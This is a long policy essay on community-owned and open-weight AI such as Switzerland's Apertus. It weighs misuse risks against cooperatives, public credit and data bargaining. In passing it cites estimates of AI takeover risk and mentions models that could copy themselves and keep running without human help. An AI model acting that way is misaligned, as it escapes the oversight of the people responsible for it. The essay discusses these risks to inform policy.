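The comparison is closer for the best company models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, but the addition was probably small, given how well the other open models had done.

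The formula sometimes understates the risk from a trailing model, because a model that is weak overall can still be the best at a particular task. Apertus, for example, covers many languages that companies neglect. If it writes one of them better than rival models, it helps fraudsters as well as local schools.

People can also commit some crimes with a model that is only adequate. Casper reports that people who make child sexual abuse images prefer open models because they can run them offline, without moderation. Existing tools make this possible, so another mediocre image model would add little risk. But volunteer groups have matched companies' image models in the past, so a community image project could have added real risk.

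Small increases in risk can add up if each developer compares its model only with the previous release. If each of 20 releases raised the chance of a serious attack by 3%, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would raise it by 81%. Bengio and colleagues warn of this problem. It mainly concerns releases that set a new record among open models, which Apertus doesn't do at present.

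That would change if companies stopped publishing weights and public models overtook the last ones companies had released. Each new public model would then be the strongest available for download, so it could add real risk. Apertus would become more dangerous in the same situation where it was most valuable as insurance. Its developers would be wise to decide beforehand which abilities to test for and which would lead them to withhold the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a system of this kind, in which developers must demonstrate more safety before opening more capable models.

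The size of the overall risk is still unknown. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025, but they don't take this as evidence of safety. They are right not to, because a disaster with a 1% chance each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in a given decade.

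### Apertus in cyber defence and attack

The Swiss have begun to discuss these risks for their own model. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, reports that models like Apertus could help defend against faster and more autonomous attacks, but that criminals could exploit the same abilities. According to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Swiss government expects AI in general to make attacks more numerous and sophisticated by reducing the technical knowledge they require, but also sees substantial advantages for defenders. The NCSC adds in *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) that the scale of autonomous AI attacks remains unclear, although AI is certainly making hackers' work much easier.

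Apertus in particular probably helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers can use any model they like, including a Chinese one without safeguards, so Apertus would rarely be their best choice. A government office might have to keep its data on its own machines and might reject a model whose training data it can't inspect. In that case, Apertus could be the best model the office is allowed to use.

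Defenders may not gain much, though. Zhang notes that they can't fully trust unreliable AI tools in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. An attacker can fail ten times and try again, but one bad mistake could do serious harm if a defender lets Apertus reconfigure a hospital's network. Apertus is therefore better suited to explaining alerts and sorting reports than to stopping an attack by itself. Defenders looking for new flaws would do better with a company's open-weight model, although those models trail the frontier too.

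### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to quantify the harms and benefits of publishing a dangerous model. Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping the models behind good safeguards. This figure averages over many years in which nobody would die and a few in which a pandemic would kill millions.

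Greenblatt thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Using Greenblatt's figure of around 30 million COVID deaths, each additional 0.1% means 30,000 more expected deaths a year. The increase would have to be about 0.33%, or the pandemics worse than COVID, to reach 100,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate is very uncertain, largely because nobody knows how many people would try to cause a pandemic.

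Greenblatt still thinks publishing would probably do more good than harm. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how to keep AI under control, and they show the public what AI can do. Such research and public awareness could reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which Greenblatt puts at roughly 30%. Greenblatt also expects takeover and other AI risks to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged over possible outcomes.

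The conclusion depends heavily on that 20%. It amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open weights would be worth 100,000 lives if it reduced the danger by one part in 16,000. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people, the reduction would have to be one part in 80. A reduction that large from publishing one model is hard to believe.

Greenblatt calls the harm from such releases "a large tax in blood" and does not campaign for them, but also advises people who worry about takeover not to campaign against them. Greenblatt would probably oppose open weights for a model that could make AI methods improve perhaps 1.5 times as fast, or one that could copy itself and keep running without human help. Open weights would also be much harder to defend for models that greatly speed up research on new biological weapons. Models may soon speed up AI research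 that much, since Epoch AI expected AI to contribute decisively to such research within a few years.

The trade-off is more favourable for a public model that trails the frontier. Such a model adds little biological danger as long as stronger open models exist, and it can still be useful for safety research. One reader of Greenblatt's essay observed that outside safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and preferred ones with 8 billion or 32 billion weights. Apertus and Olmo come in those sizes, and their developers also publish the training data. But they would do less to raise public awareness, because they give people little idea of what frontier models can do.

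### What restriction can achieve

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that keeping the weights private would mostly contain the danger. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, doubts this. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and foreign providers that nobody monitors. Restrictions could then reduce what regulators can see more than they reduce the risk.

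Gomes supports this with evidence from other restrictions. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said they knew or suspected that employees at their organisations were using forbidden public AI tools. US prosecutors also broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion leaves the world less safe than unrestricted access would. An employee who secretly uses ChatGPT is still subject to OpenAI's safeguards. A rule that stops nine out of ten would-be attackers may also be worth having even if the tenth evades it.

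Gomes makes a stronger case about dependence. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips AI needs. Elsewhere, organisations often have to run a small model on ordinary machines or send their data abroad. Without open weights, they would have to send it abroad or go without AI.

Gomes also accepts that users can strip the safeguards out of the same weights that give a country independence. The proposed solution is for an international body, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to control the chips, which could record what they run or refuse large unverified jobs. This might prevent some misuse, but whoever operated the controls would also have power over every cooperative that used the chips. They could switch off a cooperative's service, which would make it a poor fallback.

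Subsidised, supervised cloud access would be less drastic. Gomes expects it to keep more users where auditors can see them, although people determined to evade supervision would still go elsewhere. A cooperative or a public library could offer it without publishing any weights.

### Who leads, and why they race

Publishing a trailing model leaves the same companies in the lead, but its effect on their incentive to race is less clear. Greenblatt speculates that open weights could slow progress by reducing the largest companies' profits and therefore their investment, but also notes that open weights help outsiders develop more capable AI. Cheap open models could also make the leading companies race harder if they could charge high prices only for their newest models. Any of these effects would come mainly from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because few customers would leave OpenAI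 for Apertus.

Open weights can still give users more control without changing who leads. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that users can truly own a model only if its weights are open; otherwise, a company lets them use it for a time and on its own terms. It also accepts that open weights leave society unable to keep criminals from using the model.

The objection is therefore too strong for most of today's community projects. Apertus is too weak to challenge the frontier companies, and for the same reason it adds little danger. Anthropic, which withheld Mythos, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Except in particular niches, critics can't easily claim that community-owned models are both too weak to matter and too dangerous to publish. Supporters face a similar problem, because a public laboratory that built a model good enough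 to compete in cyber conflict would have the same reasons as Anthropic to keep the weights private.

### When nobody needs people's work

Another objection applies even if every model is harmless and nobody publishes weights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a coup or a rogue AI, because firms and governments no longer needed them.

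People influence firms and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also because firms and governments depend on them. Firms need workers, and about 60% of US GDP goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and take some account of their wishes. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs less from its citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

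AI could put every government in a similar position. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster, cheaper competitors with less oversight. Countries that kept people in charge of defence or economic planning would fear falling behind their rivals. As wages disappeared, governments could support people with taxes on AI profits, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. People might remain rich and still have less and less say. In the worst case, they would be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them.

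Who owns the models makes little difference to this argument. If thousands of equally matched firms replaced their workers with AI, no single firm would dominate, but people would still lose influence. Community-owned AI might even speed up that loss by making automation acceptable to institutions that distrust companies. For example, Ticino's translation service handles documents that the canton didn't want to send to a commercial provider and that people might otherwise have translated.

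*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes and new laws, or leave automated firms without enough customers. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. If they are right, voters would need to act while governments still depend on them.

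### If every firm were a cooperative

Suppose workers own every firm, with one vote each, and every firm owns its AI. Two freight cooperatives compete for the same customers. In both, AI plans the deliveries and members review the plans before the lorries leave. The review catches some mistakes and gives members a say in their work, but it takes time, so each cooperative has to decide whether to keep the review.

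If both cooperatives keep the review, each member earns 10 and values the review at 4, for a total of 14. If only one drops it, that cooperative can cut its prices and take customers from the other. Its members then earn 16 each, while the other's members earn 3 and keep a review they value at 4, for a total of 7. If both drop it, they compete by passing the savings on to customers, so each member earns 10 and has no review.

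| | The other cooperative keeps the review | The other cooperative drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Members keep the review | 14 | 7 |
| Members drop the review | 16 | 10 |

Members do better by dropping the review whatever the other cooperative does. Both cooperatives therefore vote to drop it, and every member ends up with 10 instead of 14. Members get some of the loss back as customers, through cheaper deliveries. But the review may also have helped people outside both cooperatives, for example by catching a dangerous route, and the members didn't take that into account when they voted.

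Ownership does matter here, because outside investors would give no weight to the 4 that members get from having a say. If members valued the review at more than 7, they would vote to keep it even if the other cooperative dropped its own. But because they can't make customers pay for the slowdown, they would then earn 3 while their rivals earned 16, and might soon be unable to replace their lorries.

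The two cooperatives could agree to keep the review, which would restore the 14. Competition law might forbid this, and a third firm could undercut them both. A national law requiring human review everywhere would solve the problem within that country, but foreign firms could still undercut domestic ones, and governments would face the same pressure in their own rivalries.

### Who gets the returns, and who is left out

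Community ownership could do more for people's incomes than for their influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and in this imaginary economy they would go to the members. A member's share of the profits is also more secure than a government benefit in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a single payer. For losses other than income, *How to Count AIs* suggests political remedies.

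To receive much of the income from AI, however, members would need to own the physical capital it uses, such as compute and robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that this capital will be the scarce resource once AI can do most work. Almost all income would eventually go to its owners, so only policies that change who owns it, or that tax and share its returns, would reduce inequality. Members would earn very little from owning a model that anyone can copy. The Inference Cooperative rents its computers, so its hosts and their suppliers would receive most of the returns.

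Suppose that wages make up a share w of national income and workers own a share k of all capital. Their share of national income is

w + k(1 − w)

If wages are 60% of income and workers own 10% of capital, workers receive 64% of all income. If wages fell to zero, they would receive only 10%, and they would have to own 64% of capital to keep their original share. Community projects own far less than that share of AI capital, since a few large American companies control most of the world's AI compute.

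Cooperatives also leave out people who aren't members. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that a broad shift to cooperatives would reduce job losses from automation. But it notes that AI affects all of humanity, not just the employees of particular companies, and argues that there is a strong case for national or international ownership of AI development.

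Automation could make this exclusion worse. A workers' cooperative admits new members mainly because it needs more workers. If a cooperative with 100 members automated everything and never replaced those who retired, the last ten would eventually share the profits that had once supported all 100. A consumer cooperative could admit anyone able to afford the dues, and a public body could include every resident of a country. But if a public body paid out the profits, people would again depend on the state for their income, a dependence Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

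## Political organisation around community-owned AI, and other uses of the money

People who depend on the state can still influence it if they organise, and some supporters of community-owned AI think it could help them organise. A cooperative brings together members who share an interest in how AI companies behave. It employs people who understand the technology, and it can lobby, go to court, advise regulators or refuse to hand over data. None of this requires a model near the frontier. But people can also do most of these things without owning any AI, so the money might do more good elsewhere.

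### Countervailing power

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith described this kind of influence in *American Capitalism* (1952). *Postwar Liberalism and "American Capitalism"* (O'Connor, 2014) explains that Galbraith thought a few large firms dominated much of the US economy and that competition no longer restrained them. In his view, the firms' workers, suppliers and customers restrained them instead, by organising into unions, farm cooperatives and large retail chains. Galbraith called this countervailing power. He thought weak groups needed help to build it, and that giving this help had become "perhaps the major domestic peacetime function of the federal government".

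A union's power comes from how much work it can withhold, not from having a better factory than the employer's. Similarly, a cooperative with a mediocre chatbot could have countervailing power if it had enough members, or members whom companies and politicians couldn't ignore.

Economists now often use the term "countervailing power" more narrowly. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, defines it as the ability of large buyers to get lower prices from suppliers, and reports that the idea has been controversial since the 1950s. In two US health-care markets, large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed. A large group of universities may therefore get little from a company that has no rivals, however well the group is organised. An open-weight service could be the alternative supplier the group needs.

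### Rural electric cooperatives

US rural electric cooperatives are a good historical test because they had no technological lead over the power companies. Even in 1960, they bought about 85% of their electricity from those companies and from public suppliers.

*Rural Lines—USA* (1981), a history by the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that financed the cooperatives, reports that only 10.9% of US farms had electricity in 1935. Rural leaders had been demanding electricity since the early 1920s, and the power industry had responded by forming a committee and building a six-mile test line in Minnesota. Farmers usually had to pay $2,000 to $3,000 a mile for a line. In 1933 Morris Cooke, an engineer advising New York's power authority, published estimates that rural lines could cost $300 to $1,500 a mile less than the power companies claimed.

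President Roosevelt created the agency in 1935 and put Cooke in charge. The utilities offered to borrow its money, but told Cooke that nearly all farms that needed electricity for major work already had it. Cooke turned them down and made his first four loans to three cooperatives and a city. In 1936 Congress told the agency to give preference to public bodies and non-profits.

The loans ran for 25 years at about 3% interest, when most loans of this type charged 6%. Kitchens and Fishback (2013), in *Flip the Switch*, estimate that the lower rate was worth 18% to 26% of the amount lent. In five years the agency lent $227 million, 90% of it to cooperatives, and the new lines reached more than 956,000 farms.

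The agency gave cooperatives legal and technical help as well as money. In many states it was unclear whether a cooperative could legally run a utility, so the agency wrote a model law, which 23 states had passed by 1940. It also trained managers and accountants and checked contracts for wholesale power. Its engineers reduced the cost of a line from about $2,000 a mile to $850.

| Date | Farms with electricity | Support for the cooperatives |
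|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 10.9% | Federal lending begins |
| Mid-1940 | Over 30% | 23 states have passed the model law |
| Mid-1942 | 38.3% | The cooperatives have just formed a national association |
| Mid-1949 | Over 78% | Lending has been permanent, at 2%, since 1944 |
| 1953 | Over 90% | |

Power companies built some of these lines too, partly because the cooperatives had shown it could be done. They also built "spite lines" to take the best part of an area before a new cooperative could reach it.

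Farmers still had to organise each cooperative. Membership cost $5, and one organiser in South Carolina sometimes accepted $2 in cash and a promise of the rest. By 1941 the cooperatives had persuaded landowners to sign more than a million permits for lines to cross their land, without using loan funds to pay them. But most of this organising came after the federal loans began. Farmers' earlier demands had helped bring about the loan programme, but without credit and suitable laws farmers had got little more than a demonstration project.

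NRECA's *History*, the association's own account, says that cooperative leaders formed the national association later still, in 1942, to answer false claims that they were hoarding copper wire during the war. Two years later Congress made the lending programme permanent and cut the interest rate. It's hard to know how much the association contributed to these changes, because the programme already had powerful supporters in Congress.

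A dispute in the 1970s gives clearer evidence of the cooperatives' political power. On December 29, 1972, the Department of Agriculture announced that new loans would fall under a different law and carry 5% interest instead of 2%. More than 3,000 people wrote to the White House or the department, and more than 100 members of the House sponsored a bill to reverse the change. By May the president had signed a law that gave the agency its own loan fund and the power to guarantee private loans. The cooperatives had protected the programme, but the standard rate stayed at 5%, and only cooperatives in hardship or meeting certain criteria could borrow at 2%.

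### What AI cooperatives could copy

Public credit would be harder to arrange for AI than for power lines. By 1980 the agency had lent or guaranteed $35.5 billion and written off only $44,478, because a power line can earn money for decades. A free model that is soon out of date offers a lender no such security. Loans would suit a cooperative data centre better, though its chips would need replacing long before a 25-year loan ended.

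The rural programme was also far larger than any community-owned AI project. Kitchens and Fishback put its first few years of lending at 0.3% of GDP, which would be roughly $90 billion in today's US economy. Current AI, the best-funded project of its kind, has commitments of a little over $400 million.

Farmers without electricity also had a stronger reason to organise, because they and their neighbours knew exactly what they were missing. Someone who dislikes OpenAI's privacy policy can usually keep using ChatGPT anyway, and may share little else with the other members of a chatbot cooperative. Universities, hospitals and translators might be easier to organise because they already have associations and face similar problems at work.

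Political strength also doesn't guarantee that members are in charge. ILSR, a US group that promotes local ownership, found that more than 70% of electric cooperatives had turnout below 10% in board elections. The Nation's *Economic Democracy and the Billion-Dollar Co-op* observes that members often don't know they are more than customers. Science for the People's *Co-ops, Climate, and Capital* draws on Spinak's 2014 dissertation, *Infrastructure and agency*, to argue that these cooperatives have largely failed to fulfil their democratic promise.

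The national association still lobbies in Washington for more than 900 cooperatives and public power districts. An AI cooperative could lobby just as effectively while most of its members ignored what it lobbied for. Its lobbying might still check AI companies, but it would be weak evidence that the public had gained much control.

### Withholding data

Access to compute depends mostly on money, but some data isn't for sale. In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, written for the RadicalxChange Foundation, Prewitt (2025) argues that groups with unique data could therefore bargain with AI companies much as unions bargain with employers. They could also use the data to improve an open-weight model until it rivals frontier models in one field. Prewitt proposes keeping models open while restricting access to the most valuable new data.

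Bargaining together helps because a company could easily replace any one source. Suppose ten hospital groups each hold a set of medical records. All ten sets are worth 100 to a developer, but any nine are worth 98. A group that negotiates alone can withhold only 2 of that value, so if the two sides split it evenly, the group gets 1, and all ten groups get 10 in total. If the groups negotiate together, and the developer can't find similar records elsewhere, they can withhold the full 100, and an even split gives them 50.

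The group loses bargaining power, however, if its members sell separately. If one member sells records that alone are worth 40 to the developer, the other nine can withhold only the remaining 60, and they get 30 between them. Prewitt accepts that a data union would sometimes have to overrule its members, as labour unions do. Overruling a member is harder to defend when the decision is about their medical history than when it is about a pay scale.

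Prewitt acknowledges a "dearth" of successful precedents. The main examples are thought experiments, such as a national hospital system that uses its patients' records to build a leading medical model. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Scholz and Esposito describe a real data cooperative, MIDATA in Switzerland, whose members decide whether researchers can use their health data. MIDATA shows that people will pool sensitive data under their own rules, but not that they can make an AI developer change its terms.

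Some data owners outside the cooperative world did get better terms. Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its users' posts in 2023, and the next year Google agreed to pay it a reported $60 million a year. Reddit is a company, however, and the people who wrote the posts had no vote on the deal. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated books, and to destroy its copies. Because Anthropic already had the books, the authors could no longer withhold them and had to rely on copyright law.

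The authors won that money without owning any AI, though they needed lawyers. A model of their own might have helped them negotiate over new work, because it would have given them another use for that work.

Data bargaining also works only in fields where the data is hard to replace. Prewitt doubts that specialised data will be critical to the best general models. A national health service might win good terms from a company on medical AI and still have no influence over its work on cyberattacks or automated research.

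### Whether cooperatives need a political programme

Some of the strongest critics of cooperatives want more of them. *Cooperative AI?* warns that politically neutral cooperatives act as "pressure valves" that make the existing system more bearable without changing it. Mondragon, the large Spanish network, grew into a multinational, and most of its workers are now not members. Several cooperative banks became conventional banks. In the United States, the Cooperative League dropped its opposition to capitalism under pressure during the McCarthy era.

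Tortorici and Scholz (2026), in *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, conclude that cooperatives need an explicit socialist programme and close ties to unions and social movements. They argue that without these, competition pushes cooperatives to behave like the companies they oppose. One of their examples is the Drivers Cooperative in New York, which introduced a bill on behalf of 80,000 drivers to help them buy electric and wheelchair-accessible vehicles and move into green jobs. The example shows that a cooperative can make demands on behalf of far more people than it employs, but the bill had not become law when they wrote.

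They are probably right about competition. Goodwill alone would not preserve human review in the two imaginary freight cooperatives, but a joint campaign for a law might.

Tortorici and Scholz's case for a *socialist* programme is weaker. The electric cooperatives won cheap credit by campaigning for a specific thing that farmers of many political views wanted, and the law required the lending agency to stay nonpartisan. They concede that a socialist turn would split the cooperative movement, and that cooperatives in India, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere already serve as political machines or support conservative governments. Being political therefore doesn't protect a cooperative from capture. An AI cooperative might do better to campaign for a few demands that its members have voted for, such as the right to move their data to another service or access for independent auditors.

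Still, a narrow aim has a cost that the electric cooperatives also illustrate. Once members have what they wanted, they may stop paying attention.

### Who coordinates the communities

Chalmers, in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, doubts that communities can govern AI by voluntary agreement. Someone has to pay for shared compute, set technical standards and settle disputes over data. Someone also has to decide who belongs to the community, which is much less obvious for users of a language model than for residents of a village. The people who attend meetings are often activists and professionals, so a small group can end up speaking for everyone. Low turnout in electric cooperatives suggests this worry is justified.

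The proposed answer is to govern AI in layers, an idea from Ostrom's work on shared resources. Farmers in eastern Spain have long managed irrigation this way. Local associations divide the water in each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes. For AI, doctors' organisations might set rules for medical use, while governments might deal with the theft of frontier model weights and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

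A federal agency also oversaw the electric cooperatives. Local members built and ran the lines, but the agency approved their managers and could refuse a loan if the project looked unsound. It could coordinate and intervene in a way that a loose network of AI cooperatives can't.

Chalmers accepts that no number of local bodies will end the concentration of frontier development, and does not want a single new framework for breaking the AI companies' power. Local bodies could still limit how companies use that power. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify a practice that relies on an unsafe tool, an insurer can charge the practice more, and a public buyer can reject the tool. Companies would then have to satisfy several independent authorities instead of winning over one regulator.

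Most of these bodies already exist, and they don't need to own AI. A community-owned project could help them by lending engineers or testing products. But one reader of the essay pointed out that professionals have their own interests. Taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe to protect their jobs.

### What else the money could buy

Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure, criticises the economics of public AI in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024). Lockwood is responding to a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposal for the US government to build its own AI, from chips to applications. Under the proposal, "more affordable mission-driven staff" would run it, but Lockwood says no such staff exist. Lockwood argues that the government might have to pay AI researchers more than the president earns to compete with industry, and would also need to offer them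 a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

Lockwood also objects that most of the money would be wasted on duplicating data centres and models that companies already have, rather than spent on using AI for public problems. A government that fails to pass a budget might also leave its chips idle. At $2 per GPU-hour, one idle week at a site with 100,000 chips would waste about $34 million. Lockwood wants the government to work with companies instead, as the US energy department and National Science Foundation already do on supercomputers.

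These objections are strong against a public frontier laboratory but weaker against smaller projects. Swiss public institutions found people to train Apertus, and the Inference Cooperative has no data centre that could sit idle.

The staffing problem also affects the alternatives to public AI. A regulator that wants to inspect frontier models has to hire specialists from the same small pool. If the computing for Apertus 1.5 was worth about $20 million, the same sum could pay 40 specialists for a year at $500,000 each, including overheads. Forty extra specialists could make a big difference to an oversight agency. But $10 billion would pay for 20,000, and there may not be that many to hire. With budgets that large, a lack of people and legal authority could limit oversight more than a lack of money.

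*Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem that works for people* (Taylor, Kehler and colleagues, Brookings, 2025) argues that national models and data centres are expensive and offer no clear route to independence or to the frontier. It proposes spending the money instead on small local models that communities train on their own data, and on tools that help large groups deliberate and make decisions together. For example, a regional energy market might use such models to check the carbon content of the power its members trade.

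This would draw on communities' local knowledge, which a frontier company may lack. But Taylor and colleagues describe prototypes and possible uses rather than results, and two of them have ties to projects of the kind they recommend. They still support a large public project, an "Airbus for AI", for the most ambitious applications.

*Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) favours sensible regulation of private companies over public ownership. It points out that public ownership can leave technical decisions to a few government experts who work without much transparency, which falls short of a democratic ideal. But it also says that legislators probably can't deliver such regulation yet, and that it may take a crisis or two before they do.

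### Whether the options compete

People who want to build public AI can push for regulation at the same time. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) presents public AI as a complement to regulation as well as an alternative. Schneier on Security calls for stronger democratic institutions alongside a public option. Prewitt thinks open models, state action and collective bargaining reinforce each other, and that none of them would prevent extreme concentration alone.

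The electric cooperatives support this view. They needed public credit and new laws to exist, and they later helped defend the programme that supplied the credit. In AI, a competition authority could stop a company from tying customers to its models, which would make it easier for them to choose a cooperative's service. The cooperative's engineers could then tell the authority whether the company had complied.

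But the options can conflict. A government could announce a public model and use it as an excuse to put off difficult legislation. Projects that rely on companies' gifts, as Public AI and Current AI partly do, may hesitate to campaign against those companies. According to *Cooperative AI?*, even the International Cooperative Alliance has partnered with Google and IBM. The electric cooperatives bought power from companies they opposed, but they could borrow from the government, which gave them more freedom to fight those companies.

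A cooperative's interests may also differ from the public's. A cooperative that runs on downloaded weights has a strong reason to oppose limits on open-weight releases, even for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Regulators would need to treat its advice on such limits like any other industry's.

How much community-owned AI competes with regulation for money and staff depends on the project. Fifty people can start a cooperative, agree on demands and write to legislators without noticeably reducing a regulator's budget. Training a model uses specialists whom an oversight agency might need. A multibillion-dollar public laboratory would be the hardest to justify over other uses of the money, because a law giving independent auditors access to frontier models might do more to address the abilities that only the leading companies have.
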